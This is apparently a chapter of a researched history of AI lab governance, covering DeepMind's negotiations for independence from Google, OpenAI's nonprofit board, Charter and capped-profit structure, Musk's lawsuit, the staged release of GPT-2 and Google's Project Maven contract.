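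Much of the detailed history comes from people who wanted DeepMind to be independent. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours and spoke to about 100 other people inside and outside the company. Hodson had 25 sources, mostly anonymous, and Hassabis refused to be one of them. The New York Times reporters interviewed more than 80 people for an article that covered several companies.

Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis hadn't liked the chapter about his attempts to leave Google, which makes it less likely that Hassabis shaped the chapter to suit himself. The chapter's figures may still be inexact, because people were recalling a confidential negotiation years after it had failed. The unsigned 2018 contract would be better evidence than further interviews.

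Mallaby also vouched for Hassabis's sincerity about safety. To show that he hadn't just believed what he was told, Mallaby described how Hassabis once listened politely at a children's birthday party while a publisher explained to him how to build AI. The story is evidence of Hassabis's good manners, but not of his sincerity about safety.

Google's reasons are much harder to reconstruct, because the public accounts of them come mostly from the people it turned down. "This made no sense given the money" may be a hostile summary of a longer argument. Google's executives might have believed, for example, that a large public company with regulators and shareholders was a more accountable owner of AGI than nine unelected directors.

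### Whether the structure would have mattered

Mallaby reports that Hassabis later came to believe that safety is not about governance structures. Hassabis had more experience of trying to build them than almost anyone, and there are good reasons to agree with him. The 2015 board had a formal mandate and distinguished members but achieved nothing. OpenAI's board had the legal power that DeepMind's founders wanted for theirs, but when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors and employees pressured it into backing down within five days.

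Failing to gain independence may also have given Hassabis more influence. In 2023 Google merged its two AI laboratories and put him in charge of the combined one. If safety depends mainly on who makes the daily decisions, having him run all of Google's AI research could matter more than having a third of the seats on a separate company's board.

DeepMind's history is weak support for this view because nobody ever tried the structure Hassabis had proposed. The 2015 board had no outside majority free of competing interests, no budget and no decisions to make until somebody built AGI. The proposed board of nine, with its own legal form and $15 billion in funding, might have failed too, but Google refused it, so there is no record to judge it by. Hassabis was also a senior executive at Google when he decided that the refusal didn't matter much, which may have influenced his judgment but doesn't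 make him wrong.

Later events suggest what was at stake in the founders' other condition, the ban on military use. In February 2025, Google deleted its own public promise about weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the accompanying blog post. In 2026, Google signed an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. Turner wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that the agreement contained no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance by AI.

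Alexander Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had tried to prevent this. He gathered about 250 signatures on a petition and wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and ways to oversee them. He sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it before Google signed. Turner campaigned against the deal and eventually resigned over it, and he warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations. Nobody disputes, however, that DeepMind's researchers had no power to block the deal.

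An independent DeepMind's board could have outvoted Alphabet's three directors and refused to supply its technology. It might equally have agreed to supply it, since by 2025 Hassabis was arguing that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI. But an objection from most of the directors would have settled the matter, whereas Turner's objection depended on someone at Google choosing to listen.

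Independence would not have slowed the development of AGI much, and the founders never said it would. Suleyman, who left DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, told the New York Times that he saw no contradiction in building a technology while worrying about it. He said that with such technologies "the goal is not to eliminate them or pause their development" but to reduce the harm. A separate DeepMind would still have been competing with OpenAI and would still have needed enormous amounts of computing power. Mallaby doubts that it could have paid for its research without an owner like Google.

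The six years of negotiation are better evidence of what DeepMind's founders cared about than most of the committees and principles of the period. The founders proposed a board on which they held only three of nine seats. They would have had little reason to do that if they had wanted only independence, as many founders do after an acquisition, whatever they think about safety. Google's conduct reflects less well on the company. It accepted an AGI board in 2014, when AGI seemed decades away and the promise helped it buy DeepMind, but rejected independent control once AI had become central to its business.

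## OpenAI's nonprofit board, charter and profit cap

OpenAI started with the independence that DeepMind's founders never got from Google. It had no owner or shares, and its directors elected one another. But it also had no parent company to pay for its computers, and within four years its founders changed the structure to raise money.

### The nonprofit of 2015

OpenAI's founding papers date from 8 December 2015 and are attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for charities in California. OpenAI's purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public. It could not operate for anyone's private gain, and it had to keep its property in charitable use permanently. If it closed, any remaining assets would go to another charity or to a government.

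These rules restricted who could profit from OpenAI much more than what it could build. The purpose clause doesn't mention safety, and it committed OpenAI to "seek to open source technology" only "when applicable". The founders privately understood this as a loose commitment. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, told Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that as they got closer to building AI "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes this exchange and compiles emails that came out in Musk's later lawsuit or that OpenAI published.

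In November 2015 Altman proposed a stricter bylaw that would have required the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. He also wanted researchers' contracts to refer to it. None of the section headings in the registered bylaws mentions such a rule.

The law also allowed a charity to own a business. In 2016 OpenAI told the tax authorities that it did not plan to enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations or play a role in developing commercial products, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, said that an organisation could change such plans if it reported the change on its tax returns.

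The Not For Private Gain campaign's *An Open Letter* argued that the nonprofit form gave OpenAI a legally enforceable duty to put the public before investors. That seems right, but few people could enforce the duty. The directors were OpenAI's only voting members, and they alone could elect or remove a director or amend the bylaws. Members of the public generally can't sue a charity for neglecting its purpose, so outside enforcement was mainly up to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. California's office received OpenAI's registration in August 2017, more than 18 months after it was due.

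### The fight over control

By summer 2017, the founders doubted that donations would be enough. Sutskever told Musk in July that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips it used for training, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought the hardware for AGI might eventually cost up to $10 billion. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat leading Dota 2 players, and that night Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

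Musk and the others agreed that the next step was probably a for-profit company, but disagreed about who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own between 50% and 60% of the shares. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats between them. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to perhaps 16 people, which would reduce his four seats to a quarter of the total.

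Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also told the jury in 2026 that Musk's control would have diminished over time (Michigan Public, 2026). But under Musk's terms, all but one of the directors had to approve each new director. Any two of his four appointees on a board of seven could have blocked every addition, so his control would have shrunk only if he allowed it.

Brockman and Sutskever were at first willing to give Musk nearly full control for two or three years, if an "ironclad" agreement ended it after that. On 20 September they changed their minds and wrote to Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that he could become a dictator if he chose. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him. Nine minutes later Musk replied that they could leave or carry on with the nonprofit, and that he would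 stop funding it until they committed to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

This letter is better evidence of concern than most of what OpenAI published in those years, because Brockman and Sutskever wrote it privately and risked losing their most important donor. They also admitted in it that the prospect of making money within a few years had kept them from objecting sooner. They had also been bargaining over their own shares, so their motives weren't purely public-spirited. Brockman wrote in his diary that November that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him", meaning Musk, as AFP's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk* quotes.

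Musk gave a different account of the talks. He testified that he had accepted a for-profit arm on the condition that "the tail shouldn't wag the dog", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He said its profits would be limited and it would cease to exist once somebody had worked out how to build AGI. Sutskever testified that Musk did not object to a for-profit structure but insisted on control and most of the economic interest, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). These accounts are compatible, because Musk could have wanted both limits on the for-profit arm and control of it.

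### The Tesla proposal

In January 2018 OpenAI considered an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens to raise money. Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about unintended effects. Musk refused to support the sale because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, and Brockman replied that the others had been coming to the same view. The safety team's objections may have influenced the outcome, but their emails don't show that the objections were decisive.

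Andrej Karpathy, who worked on AI at Musk's car company, Tesla, suggested a different source of money. OpenAI could attach itself to Tesla and help it build self-driving cars, and Tesla could spend the extra revenue on AI research. Musk forwarded the suggestion to Brockman and Sutskever on 1 February, adding that Tesla was the only path with any hope of rivalling Google. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) said that Musk had offered a starting budget of a billion dollars, and explained that its staff did not want to work at Tesla.

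Brockman and Sutskever had already raised a better objection in September, when they discussed buying a chip company through Tesla. They said that Tesla's duty to its shareholders could conflict with OpenAI's mission. DeepMind was in much the same position inside Google.

Brockman wanted to expand OpenAI instead, from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He thought it should try to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He also believed OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. The previous July, Amodei's safety team had two people.

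### The staff meeting of February 2018

On 20 February 2018, Musk told a meeting of about 50 or 60 employees that he was leaving OpenAI's board. Joshua Achiam, who had joined as an intern five months earlier, described the meeting to the jury in 2026. Musk said that he had a conflict of interest because Tesla would be recruiting the same engineers, and that he wanted to develop AGI faster than OpenAI was. Several members of the safety staff asked what would happen if he started a race. Achiam told him that a race would be unsafe, and Musk called him a "jackass", Piedmont Exedra reported.

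Amodei and another colleague, David Luan, later gave Achiam a golden donkey trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI's lawyers displayed the trophy in court, but the judge would not admit it as evidence. Brockman also testified about the meeting and recalled Musk arguing that there was no point in the sheep deciding on safety if the wolves did not.

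Achiam and Brockman were describing a conversation from eight years earlier, and both stood to lose if Musk won. Achiam admitted that his shares in OpenAI were worth more than $10 million, and Brockman valued his at $30 billion. But their accounts agree on the main point, that Musk wanted to move quickly and his staff challenged him over it.

By Achiam's account, Musk was afraid that another company would reach AGI first and misuse it. Staff objected to a race in 2018, but OpenAI's founders had already joined one out of the same fear as Musk's. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

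### What OpenAI promised in the Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, seven weeks after the meeting. Altman had sent Musk a draft a week earlier, and Musk replied "Sounds fine". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

| Part of the Charter | What OpenAI promised | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | To make AGI benefit everyone, either by building it or by helping others do so | How to tell whether everyone had benefited |
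| Broadly distributed benefits | To use its influence for all, avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power", and minimise conflicts of interest | How much concentration was too much |
| Long-term safety | To do the research needed to make AGI safe, get others to adopt it, and help a careful competitor that came close first | How much research was enough, and when to help |
| Technical leadership | To stay at the "cutting edge" of AI capabilities | What to do if this made a race worse |
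| Cooperative orientation | To work with other institutions and publish most of its research for the time being | When safety would justify secrecy |

In its charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act in another's interest, such as a trustee who manages a child's inheritance. The child can sue if the trustee misuses the money, but members of the public can't sue OpenAI for breaching its declared duty to humanity.

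OpenAI's promises on safety and technical leadership were hard to keep at the same time. It worried about a competitive race that left no time for precautions, but it also committed to staying at the front because it thought safety advocacy alone would not have enough influence, much as Amodei argued in 2017. The argument is reasonable, but every developer that accepts it will try to lead.

OpenAI warned in its Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less in future. Ten months later, it cited such concerns when it withheld the full version of GPT-2.

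### The merge-and-assist clause

OpenAI promised in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Before acting on this promise, OpenAI would have to decide whether the competitor shared its values, whether it was careful enough, how likely it was to succeed, and whether it was ahead. The Charter names no outside judge for these questions. Suppose OpenAI's leaders thought that a careful competitor had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. They could keep competing if they put their own chances at 65%, because the competitor would not be ahead. Two developers that each believed they were slightly ahead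 could both make this promise and still race each other until one of them built AGI.

The people making the judgement would also have strong reasons to get it wrong. Researchers tend to think well of their own work, and by the time AGI was close, giving up might cost them a fortune. An impartial panel would have helped if it had access to confidential research at both companies.

No outsider had an obvious right to enforce the clause. A competitor hoping for OpenAI's help had no contract with it. An attorney general could act if OpenAI abandoned its charitable purpose, but would have struggled to argue that continuing to build AGI was uncharitable because another developer was doing it well.

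The clause has been public since April 2018, when OpenAI put it on its website. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered the new Charter on 10 April. In March 2019, OpenAI repeated the promise to step aside. Some reports in 2026 still treated the clause as a revelation, including gentic.news, which called it a "bombshell". The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, although index.vn reported that new principles the company published that April left out the promise.

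### A hundredfold limit on profit

OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion of backing in 2015. As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, Fortune (2024) reported. In December 2018, Musk wrote to the other founders that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a capped-profit company in which investors and employees could make money up to a limit and the nonprofit kept control. The announcement, *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019), set the limit for the first investors at 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The values in the first column below are invented.

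| Value of the $10 million stake without a limit | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

Very few investments return even 50 times the original stake, so the profit cap would rarely apply. It was meant for the unusual case in which AGI made OpenAI worth more than any company in history. OpenAI expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff. If that happened, the nonprofit would receive most of the money.

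The cap was higher than the one Altman had first considered. In March 2018, Shivon Zilis, an adviser who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, told him that Altman was thinking of a 50-fold cap for four or five large companies. The difference suggests that OpenAI and its investors bargained over the number, though the two offers were for different investors and so don't prove that OpenAI made a concession. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. In January 2023, Microsoft projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion it had committed by then, about seven times its investment, according to GeekWire.

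Charities commonly have for-profit subsidiaries. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer who testified for OpenAI, found that 92 of the 100 largest American charities had one, and that in most cases the charity had less control than OpenAI's nonprofit did. His example was a trust that runs a school for poor children and owns the much larger Hershey chocolate company. Hershey can maximize profit without harming the school's pupils, but OpenAI's founders thought that pursuing profit could make OpenAI's product dangerous.

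### What the nonprofit could do

The new company was a limited partnership. The nonprofit was the general partner and made the decisions, while investors and employees were limited partners, with a financial stake but no control. The limited partners all signed papers that opened with a warning, in a large purple box, that the company's duty to the Charter came before their returns, even if they lost everything. Altman told Musk that all the investors understood "they should never expect a profit".

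OpenAI's legal documents made it harder for an investor to sue if the company gave up a profitable product or merged with a safety-conscious competitor. They protected directors who wanted to keep the Charter's promises, but gave nobody a way to force unwilling directors to keep them.

The board had eight members in March 2019. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Tasha McCauley and Zilis did not. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any time, and those who did could not vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. This safeguard was stronger than any that Google's councils had, but it depended on directors recognising conflicts, and some had close ties to investors. Hoffman's charitable foundation, for example, was one of the first investors.

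The directors could also change their own bylaws. The original bylaws allowed at most seven directors, so the board must have raised the limit before March 2019.

At least one director had doubts about the new company. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Karnofsky thought the deal seriously undervalued the nonprofit, and that notes from the time showed him voting against it. The minutes recorded an abstention instead, apparently without his consent. OpenAI replied that several employees remembered him abstaining. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised the investigation, and the blogger thezvi quoted it at length in *OpenAI #16*.

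The nonprofit had little capacity of its own to supervise the company. Most of OpenAI's employees moved to the partnership, which had about 100 staff. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. There may have been some he didn't know about, but directors without staff have to get most of their information from the managers they oversee.

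### Microsoft's billion dollars

On 22 July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. The two companies agreed to build supercomputers on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft became the "preferred partner" for selling OpenAI's technology (Microsoft, 2019). OpenAI's chairman, Brockman, wrote that building a product would have covered the organisation's costs but changed its focus, so OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead (OpenAI, 2019).

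Satya Nadella confirmed in court that under the early agreements Microsoft would have no rights to anything OpenAI built after reaching AGI. If those terms had lasted, Microsoft would have had no claim on the technology that worried OpenAI's founders most, though it could still have profited from chatbots.

Neither company's announcement mentioned mergers. Farrow and Marantz reported that before the deal Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, the first of which was to keep the merge-and-assist clause, and that Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that someone had added a provision allowing Microsoft to block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, even after Amodei read it aloud, until a colleague confirmed it. Altman told The New Yorker that he did not remember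 this.

The contract isn't public, and Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors. But the reporters had his notes from his time at OpenAI, and Altman did not deny the account in his answer. Nadella's testimony is loosely consistent with it. He agreed that three deals between 2019 and 2023 had given Microsoft a right to take part in "major decisions" affecting how OpenAI commercialised its technology, but he did not say that this right dated from the first deal.

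Amodei's 80% is probably too high, even if the provision was exactly as he described. The Charter committed OpenAI to stop competing and to assist, which it could do without a formal merger by publishing its methods or lending its researchers. But a merger would have been the surest way to end a race, and four months earlier OpenAI had described the promise as a willingness to "merge". Much of the computing power it could have offered a competitor would also have come from Microsoft.

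If Amodei is right about the provision, Microsoft could have sued to stop a merger, but nobody could have sued to demand one. OpenAI would have given up its freedom to merge in its first large commercial deal, just over a year after publishing the Charter.

### The structure under pressure

In November 2023, the nonprofit's board used its most important power and voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. It relied partly on a report by Sutskever, then a director, who accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". No investor could vote to stop this. But Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, hundreds of them said they would go, and the board took Altman back. Sutskever testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

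The board had the legal control promised in 2019, but it could not stop the company's employees from leaving. The 2019 structure had made this more likely, since it gave employees shares to lose and made OpenAI depend on one large partner. While Altman and the board discussed new directors, Nadella objected to two candidates with ties to Microsoft's competitors, though he pointed out that the board could have ignored him.

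In 2025 OpenAI converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The restructuring removed the cap on Microsoft's returns and gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology even after AGI. The foundation ended up with about 26% of the company, less than Microsoft. That fixed share is valuable if OpenAI does moderately well, but the original arrangement would have paid the nonprofit far more if AGI brought in much more than the limits on investors' returns, which is the case it was designed for.

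### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and the trial took place in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He claimed that his donations of about $38 million had created a charitable trust, and that the defendants had breached it by turning OpenAI into a business and had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping them. Ruwitch (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* that Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed and up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit.

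OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he had failed to get control of it. Sutskever testified that he knew of no such promise to Musk, according to Courthouse News. The emails also supported OpenAI's case. When Altman sent Musk an advance copy of the capped-profit announcement in 2019, Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the company.

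On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found, after deliberating for two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's founders had made Musk a binding promise or broken one. Even if it had, the decision would have concerned what OpenAI owed a donor. Musk had not asked the jury to rule on the promise to help a safer competitor.

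## Products, contracts and models withheld over safety or ethics

OpenAI's promise to help a safer competitor would require no sacrifice until such a competitor appeared. Some other decisions from those years required an immediate sacrifice, as companies turned down a contract, kept a product off the market or held back a model they had already built.

Restraint here means giving up something of value because it might do harm. It can look the same from outside when a company delays a product because it doesn't work well yet, cancels a contract because its staff are protesting, or withholds something because secrecy attracts press coverage. Real decisions often mix these motives, so it helps to ask whether the company would have done the same with no protests and no press attention.

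| Decision | Money at stake | Who pushed for it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google declines to renew Project Maven (June 2018) | $15 million at first, perhaps far more later | Google's employees | Google signed a new Pentagon AI agreement in 2026 |
| Google stays out of the JEDI contract (October 2018) | Up to $10 billion over ten years, if it had won | Unclear | Google joined the replacement contract in 2022 |
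| Google declines to sell general facial recognition (December 2018) | Unknown | Google's own reviewers | The refusal lasted into the 2020s |
| OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 (February 2019) | None known | OpenAI's own staff | OpenAI released it after nine months |
| Microsoft refuses some facial recognition sales (by April 2019) | Unknown | Microsoft's managers | In 2020 it ruled out sales to American police until a federal law existed |

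### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and could write a page or more of coherent prose, though this usually took a few tries. It sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

In *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), OpenAI released a technical paper and a version of its language model less than a tenth the size of the full one. It withheld the full model, the training code and the data because it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. These concerns were all about misuse by people, not about the model acting on its own.

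OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that few would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss when to publish. It promised to discuss the decision again in six months but did not commit to releasing the full model.

The plan for a staged release, in which a developer publishes smaller versions first and watches for misuse, came later. MIT Technology Review reported in August that OpenAI had revised its stance in May. By November, OpenAI was referring to its "original staged release plan", which makes the process sound more settled than it was in February.

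| Release | Parameters | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million | Announced the full model and withheld it |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Began sharing the two larger versions with selected partners |
| August 2019 | 774 million | Published early findings and a model-sharing agreement |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | Released a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

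OpenAI at first gave the sizes of the two smallest GPT-2 models as 117 million and 345 million parameters. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) establishes the date of the last release.

### What the partners found

Four universities and institutes studied GPT-2 for OpenAI. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed its articles. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had picked out some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% figure reflects human selection as well as GPT-2's output.

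Cornell researchers later asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2 out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI saw the small gap between the last two as a reason to release the full model, which it thought would add little to what was already public.

The weakness of this reasoning is that if a developer considers only how much more dangerous each model is than the previous one, it can release almost anything in small enough steps. The last gap was small partly because OpenAI had already released the version just below.

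The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and the copies produced propaganda for all four ideologies. So OpenAI knew before the final release that extremists could misuse the model, but it didn't know whether any of them would.

The University of Texas studied how easily software could recognise GPT-2's text, and OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. If a website received a million posts, 10,000 of them from a language model, a detector that was wrong about 5% of each kind would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so only 16% of its flags would be right. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and 990 human ones, and 91% of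 its flags would be right.

The fourth partner, the University of Oregon, worked on tests for bias. For the final release, OpenAI also looked for gender, racial and religious bias and published a model card, a type of document Mitchell and Gebru had introduced that January.

By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had come across people discussing using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. This is weak evidence that the full model was harmless, because OpenAI had not yet released it, and the next largest version had been public for less than three months. The company acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

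OpenAI chose its own partners for GPT-2, which could have made them reluctant to report embarrassing findings. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it. There is no sign that GPT-2's partners withheld anything, and Middlebury's findings were unflattering.

### Whether withholding GPT-2 was worth it

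Many academic researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Nolan (2025) recalled in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that OpenAI had given selected news outlets limited access to a demonstration of a model that other scientists could not examine. The press access doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted attention or a public debate about risky models, since either would have been a reason to brief journalists.

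Another objection was that secrecy harmed science. Researchers check one another's results by running them, and a university group without OpenAI's computers could not easily train its own copy. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site of the teaching group fast.ai, made a case for release because that side had received little careful thought, but left open whether OpenAI should have released the model. In computer security, a "zero-day" is a flaw that defenders have had no time to fix. Security researchers have long argued about when to publish such flaws, since publication helps both attackers and defenders.

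The most damaging objection to withholding GPT-2 was that others could copy it. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Within days of OpenAI's August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own full-size model, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 to train. After that, anyone who wanted a model of that size could download one. OpenAI still waited until November to release its own, explaining that it wanted to give the community a test case of the whole process, but the last ten weeks or so of the delay prevented very little.

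Some groups followed OpenAI's example. The software company Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington at first withheld the largest versions of their own model, GROVER. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he would publish his attempt to copy GPT-2, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's researchers and others. A norm of caution was apparently possible, but one group that disagreed was enough to make the others' caution pointless.

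Defenders of withholding GPT-2 had never relied on the model itself being terribly dangerous. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that considering the impact and misuse of models before release was the only sustainable path for AI research. On this view, OpenAI was practising with a model whose release would probably do little harm, so that developers would have habits and working relationships ready when a more dangerous one arrived.

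The rehearsal did leave behind a method, staged release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) noted that some people still recommended it, though others disputed it, and described how it can fail. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted servers before publishing the model, and somebody leaked the model after 12 days. Serious research on social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years, according to the paper's estimate.

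Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement and later moved to Anthropic, described it in *Import AI 375* (Clark 2024) as the work of "wild-eyed technologists" who had made very confident claims. His main regret, which *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison 2024) quotes, was that he and others had "a poor record" of judging when, on what scale and how badly AI risks would come true. He still thought that well-founded forecasts of these risks come true eventually, but he considered the poor record a serious problem for anyone using such forecasts to justify policy in the present. He stood by one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor AI's capabilities and effects more systematically.

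OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model is weak evidence of concern about safety, because OpenAI gave up little by making it. It had no products in February 2019 and lost no known revenue. It lost some goodwill among academics but gained a great deal of attention, so a laboratory that cared only about attention might have made the same choice. The decision seems more valuable as research, since OpenAI published what it learned, including results that made its own detector look inadequate.

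### OpenAI's later account of GPT-2

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, gives a different explanation for the caution. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden jump. If so, developers could practise for that moment only by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress, in which releasing systems and learning from their use makes the next ones safer, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

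Miles Brundage, who helped plan the GPT-2 release and later headed OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He said that no part of the decision had depended on a sudden jump. According to Nolan, he argued that the release was an early example of iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He feared that the new account would make caution look foolish, and that people with concerns would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before the company would hold anything back.

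OpenAI's 2019 statements mostly support Brundage. The February announcement concerns disinformation and spam, and doesn't mention a sudden jump to AGI as a reason for withholding the model. But OpenAI also said then that it hoped the experiment would serve as a case study, so the 2025 account is right that practice was part of the purpose. Practising makes sense whether AGI comes suddenly or gradually. Both sides had a stake, since Brundage was defending his own work and OpenAI its habit of releasing products quickly.

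OpenAI seems to have softened the text. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi quotes an earlier version that refers to caution "disproportionate to their apparent power" and says that OpenAI "didn't release the model". The later wording is "initially didn't release the model", which reflects the model's eventual release.

thezvi thought the fears about GPT-2 looked silly only in hindsight, and that the point of gradual deployment is to test such fears while the developer can still turn the system off. That doesn't quite describe GPT-2. Once OpenAI had published a version, anyone could keep a copy, and all it could do was stop before the next one. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that the term has become vaguer since GPT-2, when it meant publishing a weaker model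 before the full one.

OpenAI kept withholding its models, but its reasons changed. When it introduced GPT-3 in June 2020, it sold access through its servers instead of publishing the model. This let it cut off abusive customers and also earn money from the model, which made withholding it much less of a financial sacrifice.

Developers in 2026 had more to lose by waiting. In *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, Constantin (2026) reported Dario Amodei's statement that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. A company with billions of dollars in sales gives something up when it delays a model for four months, although the delay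 can also improve the product.

### Project Maven and the JEDI contract

In September 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage, which analysts had been doing by eye. Google did not announce its role, but the news site Gizmodo revealed it the following March. Staff petitioned against the work, and about a dozen employees resigned in protest. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud division, told staff that Google would not renew its Maven contract when it expired in March 2019.

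Google had told employees that the contract was worth $9 million. According to leaked emails, its share was $15 million over 18 months, and its sales staff expected the programme's budget to reach $250 million a year. Even all of that budget would have been less than 0.2% of the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was $137 billion. But it would have been about 4% of the cloud division's $5.8 billion revenue, a noticeable loss for a division trying to catch up with Amazon and Microsoft.

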